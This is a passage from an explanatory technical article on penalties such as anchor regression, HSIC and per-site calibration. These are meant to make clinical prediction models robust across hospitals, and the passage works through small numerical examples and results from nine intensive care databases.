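The theorem for linear models does not carry over to trees. Londschien and colleagues cite only a very preliminary result for an unlimited γ and otherwise rely on intuition from the linear case. They do point out that trees extrapolate more safely than linear models. A tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of observed outcomes, while a linear model's predictions can grow without limit.

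### From covariance to independence

Both versions of the anchor penalty depend only on averages. If the residuals average zero at every hospital but are ten times larger at one than at the others, the penalty is still zero. Detecting this difference requires a measure of dependence that uses more than averages.

The usual measure of association is the covariance, Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. It is zero when a and b are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent. Two variables are independent exactly when Cov(s(a), t(b)) is zero for all bounded continuous functions s and t. Nobody can check all these functions one by one, so the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) covers a very large family of them at once by comparing patients in pairs.

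It does this with *kernels*, which score how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for values much further apart than the width σ. For n patients, the analyst fills one n × n table K with the similarity of every pair in the inputs (or the site), and a second table L with the similarity of their residuals. Centring a table means subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average, which the matrix H, with entries 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, does in one step. The estimate is

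HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace multiplies each entry of the centred K by the matching entry of L and sums the products. The result is large when patients who resemble each other in K also have similar residuals, so HSIC is in effect a covariance between two tables of similarities.

In an example with four patients, two come from hospital A and two from hospital B, and K is 1 for a pair from the same hospital and 0 otherwise. The row, column and overall means of K are all 0.5, so the centred entries are 0.5 for the same hospital and −0.5 for different hospitals. The trace is therefore half the difference between the sum of L over pairs from the same hospital and the sum over pairs from different hospitals. With σ = 1, two residuals have a similarity of 1 if they are equal, 0.607 if they are 1 apart and 0.135 if they are 2 apart.

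Let the residuals be −1 and 1 at hospital A, and 0 and 0 at hospital B. The entries of L for A are 1, 1, 0.135 and 0.135, because the table includes each patient paired with himself and lists every other pair twice. They add up to 2.27, and the four entries for B add up to 4. The eight entries for pairs from different hospitals are all 0.607 and add up to 4.85. Half the difference between 6.27 and 4.85 is 0.709, and dividing by (4 − 1)² = 9 gives 0.079. The table sets this beside two other cases:

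| Residuals at A | Residuals at B | Anchor sum Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ² | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 4 | 0.384 |

In the middle row, the hospitals differ only in the spread of the errors. The anchor sum is zero there, but HSIC is not. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

### Errors independent of the inputs

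Greenfeld and Shalit credit Mooij and colleagues with first using HSIC as a training loss, in 2009 work on learning causal graphs. Greenfeld and Shalit adapted it to prediction for patients or images that differ from the training data. Their loss is HSIC(X, Y − h(X)), the dependence between the inputs X and the residuals of the model h, with no separate term for prediction error.

A toy example motivates the use of HSIC. X is 0 or 1, Y always equals X, and X = 0 is very rare. The two candidate models are one that always predicts 1 and one that predicts X − 0.01. If X = 0 occurs in one case out of 20,000, the first model has a mean squared error of 0.00005 and the second 0.0001, so minimizing squared error selects the first. If the two frequencies swap in new data, the first model's error rises to almost 1, while the second's stays at 0.0001. Minimizing HSIC on the original data selects the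 second model because its residual is always 0.01 and so does not depend on X.

A data set of 100,000 patients would need similarity tables with ten billion entries each. Training therefore uses small random batches:

1. Draw a batch of m patients.
2. Compute their residuals under the current model.
3. Fill the two tables of similarities, one for the inputs and one for the residuals.
4. Compute tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)² and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce it.
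5. Repeat until the loss stops falling, then restore the constant.

The last step is needed because HSIC depends only on differences between residuals, so a model whose predictions are all 0.2 too high has the same loss as one that is right. After training, Greenfeld and Shalit add a constant to every prediction, equal to the mean outcome minus the mean prediction in the training data. If outcomes average 0.3 and predictions 0.5, they add −0.2. The HSIC-X paper's formula for this step has the opposite sign, and applying it as printed would double the error. The correct constant is still calculated from the training patients, so it can be wrong at a hospital where the disease is more or less common.

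The theory assumes that the outcome is a fixed function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of them:

Y = f*(X) + ε

A yes-or-no outcome cannot meet this assumption exactly when risk varies between patients. Under the correct model, a patient with a 10% risk has a residual of −0.1 or 0.9, while a patient with a 50% risk has a residual of −0.5 or 0.5. If the assumption does hold, and the kernels are rich enough to represent the difference between f* and h, an HSIC of zero means that the model equals f* up to a constant.

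Models rarely reach zero, so the more practical theorem bounds the damage. It covers new populations in which the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged and only the mix of patients differs. For each kind of patient, take the ratio of their frequency in the new population to that in the training data. If this ratio varies smoothly enough with the inputs, with a complexity of at most M₁, then

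loss in the new population − loss in training ≤ M₁ × M₂ × √HSIC

where M₂ limits the complexity of the loss function. A smooth change in the age mix has a small M₁, and a sudden concentration on a few unusual patients has a large one. If the new hospital has patients with measurements that never occur in the training data, the ratio does not exist and the theorem does not apply.

Greenfeld and Shalit state this bound without the square root, but it is needed because they define HSIC as the square of a norm, and the norm itself bounds the largest covariance used in the proof. In the middle row of the four-patient table, with many more patients in the same pattern, HSIC approaches 0.044, while suitable functions of site and residual have a covariance of 0.21, the square root of 0.044. The corrected bound still falls to zero as HSIC does, but more slowly. An HSIC of 0.0001 limits the extra loss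 to 0.01 × M₁ × M₂ instead of 0.0001 × M₁ × M₂.

The team also proved that, for model families of limited flexibility, HSIC on a large enough training sample is close to its true value for every model in the family at once, so a low training loss indicates a low true loss.

### Errors independent of the site

Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, applied HSIC to the second design. Their method, HSIC-X, minimises the dependence between the residuals and an outside variable Z, which can be the site. They show what this adds to a penalty on averages with the following example, in which Z, the hidden cause U and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables:

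X = ZU + noise

Y = X + U + noise

Whatever the value of Z, the average of X is zero, and so is the average of Y. A model that predicts Y as b times X therefore has a mean residual of zero at every value of Z, for every slope b. The anchor penalty is zero for all of these models and cannot tell them apart. The spread of the residuals does depend on Z. Its variance is

(1 + (1 − b)Z)² + (1 − b)² + 1

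With b = 0, the variance is 3 at Z = 0, 6 at Z = 1 and 11 at Z = 2. Only the causal slope, b = 1, keeps the variance constant across Z, at 2. HSIC detects the changes in variance at other slopes, so it identifies the causal slope.

Ordinary least squares also finds a slope of 1 here, because Z is positive as often as negative and the association between X and U cancels out. The team's simulations include a case where the association does not cancel out, with X = Z × noise + U and Y = −2X − 4U + noise. Z again affects only the spread of X. If Z is standard normal, least squares gives a slope of −4 instead of −2. Its expected squared error at a given Z is 4Z² + 5, whereas the causal slope has an error of 17 at every Z. Least squares therefore has the larger error at Z = 3 (41 against 17) and the smaller error at Z = 0 (5 against 17). With 1,000 simulated observations, HSIC-X came much closer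 to the causal function than least squares did when Z affected only the spread.

As the error of 17 shows, independence alone can be a poor guide to accuracy. Many models may also satisfy it equally well. The variant HSIC-X-pen therefore adds the prediction loss ℓ back in and minimises

HSIC(residuals, Z) + λ × Σᵢ ℓ(rᵢ)

Increasing γ moves anchor regression away from ordinary training, while increasing λ moves HSIC-X-pen towards it. The paper's pseudocode weights the two terms by λ and 1 − λ instead, so λ values are not interchangeable between the two versions.

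To choose λ, Saengkyongam and colleagues test whether the trained model's residuals are independent of Z, and take the largest λ for which the test does not reject independence. This selects the most accurate model whose residuals pass the test, but the choice depends on sample size. The test rarely rejects independence when there are few patients, so λ may end up so high that the penalty has almost no effect. With hundreds of thousands of patients, the test may reject every model because of trivial dependence.

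The loss has many local minima, so training can get stuck. The team starts from the least squares solution and restarts from random parameters if the residuals fail an independence test after training. In the simulations with known types of function, runs that started at the true causal parameters did hardly any better, so local minima seem to have done little harm there.

If a model's residuals are independent of Z in the training population, its expected loss stays the same under every new distribution of Z that contains no new values. The most accurate of these models also has the lowest possible worst-case loss, provided the potential changes to the distribution of Z include one that removes the link between the hidden causes and the inputs that Z affects. Both results are theorems, and neither requires linear relations or enough information to identify the causal function.

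However, both assume that Z affects the outcome only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Anchor regression does not make this assumption. The theorem also excludes new values of Z. If Z is a hospital label, it therefore does not cover new hospitals, only a different mix of the old ones. If Z is a measured property such as the scanner's field strength, the theorem covers a new hospital whose field strength lies within the range of the training data.

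### Batch size, kernel width and small sites

In small batches, HSIC is above zero even for independent variables. Dealing the four residuals −1, 1, 0 and 0 to the two hospitals at random gives an average HSIC of 0.090, which is more than the 0.079 in the table. Four patients thus provide no evidence of dependence. In larger batches with the same pattern, the real difference in spread stands out:

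| Patients in batch | HSIC | Average after random shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 32 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| 128 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.045 | 0.0006 |

Greenfeld and Shalit used batches of 32 for linear models and 128 for microscope images, and Saengkyongam and colleagues used 256. In HSIC-X-pen, the batch size also changes the balance between the prediction loss and the dependence penalty. The pseudocode sums the loss over the batch and does not normalize the trace in the penalty, so doubling the batch size roughly doubles the loss and quadruples the penalty. Anyone who changes the batch size therefore has to choose λ again.

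The kernel width determines how much each kind of difference counts. With a width of 1, the difference in means in the four-patient example gives an HSIC about five times as large as the difference in spread. With a width of 10, the ratio is more than 500, so HSIC becomes almost a penalty on averages. If the width is far smaller than the typical distance between residuals, the kernel treats each patient as similar only to himself, and the loss barely changes when the model changes. Saengkyongam and colleagues set the width by the *median heuristic*, which is based on the median distance between pairs of residuals. They recompute it during training because the residuals change in size. Their proof that HSIC-X approaches the causal function with enough data assumes a fixed width, and they acknowledge this mismatch.

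The first design has another problem when inputs have thousands of features. Distances between patients then tend to be similar, and a hospital signature in a few genes hardly changes them, so the table K may not separate the hospitals even though a classifier easily could.

Both kinds of penalty give small sites little protection. The anchor sum weights each site's squared mean residual by its number of patients, so a mean residual of 0.2 at a site with 50 patients adds as much as one of 0.02 at a site with 5,000. For HSIC with a same-site kernel, a site's weight is the square of its share of the patients, so a site with 1% of the patients has a weight of 0.0001, while a site with half of them has a weight of 0.25. The smaller site is also missing from 72% of random batches of 32 patients and 8% of batches of 256.

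Giving every site equal weight would fix this imbalance but make the penalty noisier. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over 25 patients varies by about 0.1 by chance, and a heavily weighted penalty would push the model to remove differences that do not exist. Splitting the data into many small sites also makes the penalty in anchor regression noisier. Each site, whatever its size, adds on average one residual variance of noise to the anchor sum, so 200 small wards add 40 times as much noise as five hospitals with the same patients.

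## When does a residual penalty remove a shortcut, and when does it reward one?

A residual penalty can make a model rely less on a measurement that some machines read too high and others too low. But if the disease is also more common at some hospitals than others, the penalty can be lower for a model that identifies the hospital than for one that uses only the patient's biology. Both effects occur in small examples where the penalty can be calculated exactly.

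### Errors independent of the inputs

Greenfeld and Shalit assume that a function f* links inputs and outcome in the training data. A model whose residuals are fully independent of its inputs equals f* up to a constant. If the inputs contain a machine's signature that predicts the outcome in those data, f* depends on that signature.

Suppose a severity score in the training data follows

Y = T + S + noise

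where T is a test result and S is 1 for hospital A's machine and −1 for hospital B's. S matters only because hospital A receives sicker patients. The model T + S leaves nothing but noise in the residuals, so HSIC is zero. The model T leaves S + noise, which averages 1 at A and −1 at B. That residual depends on S, which is one of the inputs, so HSIC is positive. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the model with the shortcut. At a new hospital that assigns patients to the two machines at random, and where severity depends only on T, the shortcut adds 1 to the mean squared error.

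This does not contradict the method's robustness theorem, which covers only changes in the mix of patients. With a shortcut, the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

Greenfeld and Shalit also show that if the residuals are independent of the inputs, the inputs contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the prediction. In the two-hospital example, the model that uses only the biomarker fails this condition. Among patients it assigns a 70% risk, 90.3% at hospital A and 36.8% at hospital B have the disease, so the signature would still improve the prediction. The model would have to use the signature to make its residuals independent of the inputs.

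### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is a diagnosis, a model's residuals usually cannot be fully independent of the inputs. Full independence is possible only if all patients have the same risk or every outcome is certain. If a patient has a true risk p strictly between 0 and 1 and the model predicts h, the residual is 1 − h with probability p and −h with probability 1 − p. For the residuals to have the same distribution for every patient, the larger value, 1 − h, and its probability, p, must be the same for everyone. Every patient must then have the same prediction and the same risk.

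Training still finds the model with the smallest HSIC, but this need not be the model with the correct risks. In the two-hospital example, half of all patients have a positive biomarker. The disease affects 70% of them and 30% of the rest. For a model that sees only the biomarker, these predictions minimise HSIC once the constant is restored:

| Width of the residual kernel | Predicted risk, positive biomarker | Predicted risk, negative biomarker |
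|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A narrow kernel treats two residuals as similar only if they are almost equal. With predictions of 1 and 0, the residual is 0 for 70% of the patients in each group, which is the largest possible overlap. The model still ranks patients correctly, but its predicted risks are far too extreme. A very wide kernel compares only averages, so it recovers the correct risks.

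Greenfeld and Shalit defend the loss for classification with a different argument. In a neural network, the residual is also the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the network's raw output, up to its sign. If the residuals are independent of the inputs, every group of patients would shift the model in the same direction during training. But this only requires residuals that average zero for every kind of patient, which a model achieves by predicting the true risks. Full independence also requires the residuals to have the same spread for every kind of patient, which predicting the true risks cannot achieve. This conflict hardly arises in their own classification tests, on handwritten digits and cell images, because the correct label is rarely in doubt.

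### A machine that shifts a measurement

Penalties on the dependence between residuals and site work best when machines shift a measurement and the patients are otherwise alike. Let U be a patient's true blood level of some substance, with mean 0 and variance 1 at every hospital. The outcome is Y = U + noise. The machine reports

X = U + δe

where e is 1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, and δ is the size of the machine's offset. A model that predicts bX has the residual

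(1 − b)U − bδe + noise

Its average is −bδ at A and +bδ at B. Leaving out the noise, which no model can predict, the objective of anchor regression per patient is

(1 − b)² + γb²δ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 1/(1 + γδ²), or 1/(1 + γ) for δ = 1. At a new hospital whose machine has an offset of t, the error in excess of the noise is (1 − b)² + b²t². The table shows it for the training hospitals and for a new hospital with an offset of 3:

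| γ | Slope b | Excess error at A and B | Excess error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising γ from 1 to 4 cuts the excess error at the new hospital from 2.5 to 1.0 but adds 0.18 to the error at the old ones. This agrees with the guarantee of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, which covers offsets up to √γ. Covering an offset of 3 requires γ = 9, and that value has the lowest error at the new hospital.

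However, the model in the last row ignores the measurement and gives everyone the same prediction. Its excess error is 1.0, as low as with γ = 4, and even the best slope lowers this by only 0.1. With a single measurement, the penalty reduces error mostly by making the model ignore that measurement.

The penalty helps more if the model has something else to rely on. If we add a second measurement of U that no machine shifts but that has random error with variance 1, least squares gives both measurements a weight of 1/3, and the excess error at the new hospital is 1.22. Setting γ = 4 lowers the weight of the shifted measurement to 0.11 and raises that of the stable one to 0.44. The excess error at the new hospital falls to 0.51, about half that of a constant prediction, while at the old hospitals it rises only from 0.33 to 0.41.

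This all assumes that the model cannot recognise the machine. If e is also an input, the model can predict X − e, which equals U exactly at both training hospitals. The residuals are then only noise and average zero at each site, so this model is optimal for every γ and the penalty has no effect. If the new machine, with an offset of 3, resembles hospital A's, the model subtracts only 1 and its predictions are 2 too high for every patient. Its excess error is 4, which is worse than least squares without the signature. The X-ray network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, so a model could easily make such a correction.

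### Hospitals with different disease rates

In the example with the shifted measurement, the hospital is unrelated to the outcome, so the model has no site shortcut to learn. The two-hospital example has one because 80% of patients at hospital A have the disease, compared with 20% at hospital B.

At A, 62% of patients have a positive biomarker, so the biomarker model predicts an average risk of 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548. The actual rate is 0.8, which leaves a mean residual of +0.252. At B, the average prediction is 0.452 and the actual rate is 0.2, so the mean residual is −0.252. A model that uses only the signature predicts 0.8 for everyone at A and 0.2 for everyone at B, so its mean residual is zero at both.

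With γ = 4, anchor regression adds three times the squared mean residual to the average error. For the biomarker model, this is 0.21 + 3 × 0.0635 = 0.401. The same comparison is possible for HSIC. The squared discrepancy between two hospitals is the average similarity of residuals within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between the two. With equally large hospitals and a kernel that is 1 for the same hospital and 0 otherwise, HSIC is one eighth of this number. The table uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for the residuals:

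| Model uses | Brier score | Mean residual at A and B | Anchor objective, γ = 4 | Squared residual discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker | 0.210 | +0.252 and −0.252 | 0.401 | 0.194 |
| Signature | 0.160 | 0 and 0 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.143 | 0 and 0 | 0.143 | 0.005 |

Both penalties are highest for the biomarker model, the only one whose performance would hold up at the third hospital. Ordinary training already favors the shortcut here, and adding either penalty increases its advantage. The ranking is the same with the score residuals that Londschien and colleagues use for yes-or-no outcomes, which average +0.42 and −0.42 for the biomarker model and zero for the other two.

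When disease rates at A and B differ less, the penalty can shift the choice from the biomarker to the machine signature. If 60% of patients at A and 40% at B have the disease, the biomarker model still has a Brier score of 0.21, while the signature alone scores 0.24. Of these two, ordinary training picks the biomarker model. But that model's mean residuals are now +0.084 at A and −0.084 at B, so each unit of γ above 1 adds 0.0071 to its objective. Once γ exceeds about 5.3, the model that uses only the machine signature has the lower objective.

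The harm shrinks as the biology becomes more informative. Let a biomarker be right in a share s of both diseased and healthy patients, and let a share p of the patients at A and 1 − p at B have the disease. The mean residual at A is then

(1 − (2s − 1)²) × (p − 0.5)

For s = 0.7 and p = 0.8, this gives the 0.252 from the table. For s = 0.95 it is only 0.057, and when the hospitals have equal disease rates it is zero. The penalty does the most harm when the signal is weak and disease rates differ a lot between hospitals, which is also when a model gains the most from using the hospital as a predictor.

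This is consistent with the theorems, because the guarantee for anchor regression covers only new sites that differ in the same direction as the training sites do. Between A and B, the signature and the disease rate change together. In a linear version of the example, the penalty protects against hospitals where both change together by a larger amount, and the signature still predicts disease well at those hospitals. A hospital that assigns patients to machines at random breaks the link between signature and disease, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

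The example does not meet the assumptions of HSIC-X, because the site is linked to the outcome in ways that do not run through the inputs. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe a variant for cases where recorded variables create this link. The variant requires independence only among patients with the same values of those variables. If hospital A has more disease only because its patients are older, comparing patients of the same age solves the problem, provided the variant's conditions on hidden causes hold. The variant does not help if the difference comes from unrecorded referral habits.

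### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

The biomarker model's residuals differ between the hospitals because the hospitals have different shares of diseased patients. At both hospitals, the residual is 0.3 for 70% of diseased patients and 0.7 for the other 30%, while it is −0.7 for 30% of healthy patients and −0.3 for the other 70%. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis therefore removes the unwanted difference.

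Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain when such a comparison is the right one. They start from a requirement on individual predictions: a prediction should stay the same if some irrelevant attribute Z had been different and everything else had not. In medicine, a patient's predicted risk should not depend on which of two machines took the image. Nobody observes the same image from both machines, so the requirement can't be checked directly. The team instead derives what it implies for ordinary data, and the answer depends on the causal arrangement:

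| Causal arrangement | Implied condition |
|---|---|
| The outcome shapes the inputs | Predictions are independent of Z among patients with the same outcome |
| The inputs influence the outcome, and a hidden common cause links Z to the outcome | Predictions are independent of Z among all patients |
| The inputs influence the outcome, and selection into the data links Z to the outcome | Predictions are independent of Z among patients with the same outcome |

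The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once Z and the part of the inputs unaffected by Z are known, the rest of the inputs add no information about the outcome.

Diagnosing a disease from an image belongs in the top row, because the disease causes the visible signs. Predicting heart attacks from blood pressure and smoking may belong in the middle row, for instance if poverty affects both which hospital people attend and their risk. The conditions in these rows apply to predictions, so a term that enforces them is an invariance penalty. When the diagnosis is held fixed, the residual is a constant minus the prediction, so residuals are independent of the site exactly when predictions are. The two kinds of penalty then impose the same condition.

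For the two-hospital example, the same squared discrepancy as before, now calculated for predictions, gives these values. The last column adds the discrepancies for diseased and healthy patients:

| Model uses | All patients | Patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker | 0.009 | 0 |
| Signature | 0.329 | 0.659 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.510 |

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis across hospitals identifies the right model. The penalty that compares all patients is also lowest for the biomarker model, but applying it strongly would make that model useless. More patients have a positive biomarker at A than at B, so predictions at the two hospitals can have the same distribution only if the model gives everyone the same risk or reverses the biomarker's meaning at one hospital. If it reverses the meaning, exactly half the patients at each predicted risk have the disease, so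 the model predicts no better than chance.

Veitch and colleagues used product reviews to test whether the penalty should match the causal structure. In one task, the model predicted from the text whether a product was clothing, and the irrelevant attribute was whether the review was positive. The product shapes the text, so this task corresponds to diagnosis. Penalising differences among reviews of the same product type made the predictions more stable when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. Penalising differences across all reviews made them less stable than using no penalty. In another task, the model predicted how many readers would find a review helpful, which the text influences. Here, the penalty across all reviews gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. These results support the theory well for text, but the team did not test medical data.

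The theory also applies to new populations that differ from the pooled training data only in the link between machine and disease. At the third hospital, for example, that link has changed, but half of the patients are diseased, as in the training data. If the association is also purely spurious and each machine's patients include both diseased and healthy people, the most accurate invariant model has the lowest possible worst-case error across all such populations. The theorem does not cover clinics with a different disease rate.

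It is less clear whether a hospital label can replace Z. In the theory, Z is an attribute whose values all occur in a single training population, as two machines do in the pooled data. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z as a label for the population itself. When they add such a label to a diagnostic example with a changing hidden cause, they get the same condition, but they call the match "essentially a coincidence".

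Hospitals can also differ in ways that should affect predictions. If the diseased patients at A are mostly advanced cases and those at B are mostly early ones, a good model gives higher risks at A even among the diseased. The penalty would reduce this difference by pushing the model to ignore signs of severity. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their method discards more information than it should if a common cause links Z to the relevant part of the inputs. A model can also satisfy the condition and still use the shortcut, because individual predictions can change with the machine even when the difference between groups averages out.

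### Calibration at every hospital

One could object that averages per hospital are too crude and that a stricter test of the residuals would expose the shortcut. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose such a test. They require the model to be calibrated at each site separately:

E[Y | f(X) = α, site e] = α

for every predicted risk α that occurs at the site. In terms of residuals, the average must be zero among all patients who have the same prediction and come from the same hospital. If patients with a predicted risk of 90% fall ill in 85% of cases at one hospital and 95% at another, the team suspects that the model relies on an unstable feature.

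This test catches some shortcuts that the anchor penalty misses. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have the disease, and a sign of local practice, such as a portable X-ray, is more common among them. At one hospital the sign appears in 90% of diseased and 10% of healthy patients, and at the other in 80% and 20%. A model that uses only this sign predicts a risk of 0.85 for patients with it and 0.15 for patients without it. Its mean residual is zero at both hospitals because the errors for these two groups cancel out. But the model fails the calibration test, since the actual risk for patients with the sign is 0.90 at one hospital and 0.80 at the other. A model that uses only a biomarker that is right in 75% of patients at both hospitals passes. HSIC also detects the difference, but only weakly, as the squared residual discrepancy of the model that uses the sign is 0.002.

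The test gives the opposite result when the shortcut comes from different disease rates. In the two-hospital example, the biomarker model fails because, among patients with a predicted risk of 0.70, 90.3% have the disease at A and 36.8% at B. The signature model passes because its predictions match the overall disease rates, 80% at A and 20% at B. The model with both inputs also passes. Its four predicted risks are correct, and none occurs at both hospitals. Wald and colleagues define an invariant classifier by comparing only predictions that occur at both sites, so their definition has no predictions to compare for this model.

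Their theorem assumes that this situation does not occur. For diagnosis, it covers a linear classifier with normally distributed features and the same disease rate at every site. If d features are spurious, a classifier calibrated at more than 2d sufficiently different sites must have zero weight on each of them. The platelet study's six hospitals would be enough for two spurious features. If all 1,749 features of that study's first classifier could carry a trace of the hospital, the theorem would require at least 3,499 hospitals.

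The linear form also matters, because a flexible model that recognises the hospital in the portable X-ray example could predict 0.90 at one and 0.80 at the other, and so be calibrated at both while still using the shortcut. In their general causal diagram, Wald and colleagues allow disease rates to differ between sites as long as recorded causes such as smoking explain the difference. But they rule out hidden variables and any direct effect of the site on the outcome.

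To train such models, the team adds a penalty called CLOvE. For each site, the penalty multiplies the calibration errors of every pair of patients and gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. CLOvE compares the model's confidence with how often the model is right, which is a weaker test than comparing predicted risks with outcomes. The biomarker model is 70% confident about every patient and right about 70% of them at both hospitals, so its penalty is zero. The two models with the signature also have zero penalty. CLOvE would therefore do no harm in this example, but it wouldn't prevent ordinary training from producing a model that uses the shortcut.

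Wald and colleagues tested the approach on lymph node slides from CAMELYON17, using a hospital that had not contributed to training. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images, averaged over four runs. DeepCORAL and IRM are two existing invariance methods, and recalibration here means adjusting the finished model's predictions on pooled validation data:

| Original training | No change | Pooled recalibration | CLOvE |
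|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| DeepCORAL | 72.4 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 74.0 |

CLOvE improved all three, but pooled recalibration accounts for about half or more of the gain. Pooled recalibration uses isotonic regression, which can merge neighbouring scores but never reverses the order of two patients, so it can raise accuracy only by changing which scores count as tumour and cannot remove a shortcut from the ranking. The accuracy of ordinary training also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the four runs. The experiment supports checking calibration site by site, but it does not establish that CLOvE made the networks stop using hospital features. Wald and colleagues regard their theory as motivation and expect that failure cases exist.

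### When site and diagnosis coincide

All these methods fail if every diseased patient comes from one hospital, A, and every healthy patient from another, B. Suppose the images from A are brighter. Either the disease or A's machine could cause the brightness, and the training data would be the same. A training method uses only these data, so it produces the same model in both cases, whatever penalty it includes. A model that relies on brightness will work at a third hospital if the disease causes the brightness, but not if A's machine does.

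The penalties fail in different ways when all the diseased patients come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B. A model that predicts 1 at A and 0 at B has no residuals, so the anchor penalty and HSIC are zero. It is also perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. Every model passes a penalty that compares patients with the same diagnosis across hospitals, because neither diagnosis occurs at both. Making predictions independent of the hospital for all patients removes the shortcut, but it also makes them independent of the disease.

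Adding some healthy patients from Hospital A would be enough to resolve the ambiguity, because comparing them with diseased patients measured on the same machine shows whether brightness goes with the disease. Veitch and colleagues require more, namely that every value of Z occur with more than one outcome.

A few exceptions may technically meet this requirement and still provide little information. In the platelet study, for example, the VU center in Amsterdam had many controls but only a handful of cases. In the most extreme pneumonia cohorts of Zech and colleagues, one hospital contributed 10 pneumonia patients and the other 990. A penalty that compares predictions among patients with pneumonia would have to estimate one side of the comparison from those 10. If their predicted risks had a standard deviation of 0.2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.06. About 88% of random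 training batches of 256, drawn from the 20,000 patients, would include none of the 10.

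## What happened when residual penalties were tested on new hospitals and laboratories?

In the worked examples, a residual penalty can help or harm depending on how the hospitals differ, and real hospitals differ in several ways at once. In the largest clinical test, Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression and anchor boosting to the records of about 400,000 intensive care patients. The penalty reduced errors slightly in some new databases and brought no reported gain in others. Penalties based on HSIC have been tested much less, on microscope images, bike rentals and simulated data, but apparently not on patients from several hospitals.

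### Nine intensive care databases

The records come from nine databases on three continents. The last two columns of the table give the share of prediction times after which the patient developed the condition.

| Database | Patients from | Stays | Circulatory failure | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | 17.8% | 10.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 93,679 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
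| MIMIC-III (part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 34,154 | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 27,115 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 22,897 | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 28,150 | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| PICdb | A children's hospital in China | 13,516 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Zigong | Chinese patients with suspected infection | 2,583 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

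The models' four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, severe kidney injury within 48 hours, the logarithm of the patient's blood lactate in 4 hours, and the logarithm of blood creatinine in 24 hours. High lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure, and high creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys. Each model received 100 to 200 inputs, which summarised the patient's recent measurements and treatments and recorded which measurements were missing.

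The team expected NWICU, PICdb and Zigong to differ most from the other six databases and used them only for testing. For these tests, it trained the models on all six of the others. To test on one of the six, it trained on the remaining five. The anchor was the name of the database.

The tests on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV are less strict than tests on a new hospital, because both datasets come from the same Boston hospital, before and after it changed its record software in 2008. A model tested on either one had trained on other patients from that hospital.

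### Gains in some databases

The table shows how much the penalty reduced the squared error for creatinine, compared with the same type of model at γ = 1. A dash means that Londschien and colleagues do not report a gain.

| Held-out database | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| PICdb | about 3% | 1–3% |
| eICU | about 1% | under 1% |
| MIMIC-III | about 1% | under 1% |
| HiRID | about 1% | – |
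| NWICU | about 1% | – |
| SICdb | – | 1–3% |
| Zigong | – | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb | – | – |
| MIMIC-IV | – | – |

Whether the penalty helped in a given database depended partly on the type of model. It helped the trees but not the linear model in HiRID and NWICU, and the linear model but not the trees in SICdb and Zigong, so it would have been hard to predict one model's result from the other's.

The largest reduction was in the children's hospital, where the outcome, log creatinine, averaged −0.38, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the six training databases.

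For kidney injury, the team measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a common score for rare events that is high when a model catches many events and most of its alarms are correct. Anchor boosting improved this score by about 4% in the children's hospital and about 1% in some of the other databases. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty also helped in only some databases, often the three the team had expected to be most different.

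These percentages are the improvements possible over a range of γ values. A hospital without its own outcome data would have to choose γ in advance and could gain less.

### What a gain of 1% is worth

Even a 1% reduction in error can require many additional patients. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 local patients has an error of 0.100, and adding another 1,000 lowers it to 0.099. A penalty that achieves the same reduction then helps as much as those 1,000 additional patients.

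To make this conversion, Londschien and colleagues drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the held-out database and trained models on these patients alone. They repeated this 20 times and took the median performance at each sample size. They then found how many local patients an ordinary model needed to match the model trained elsewhere.
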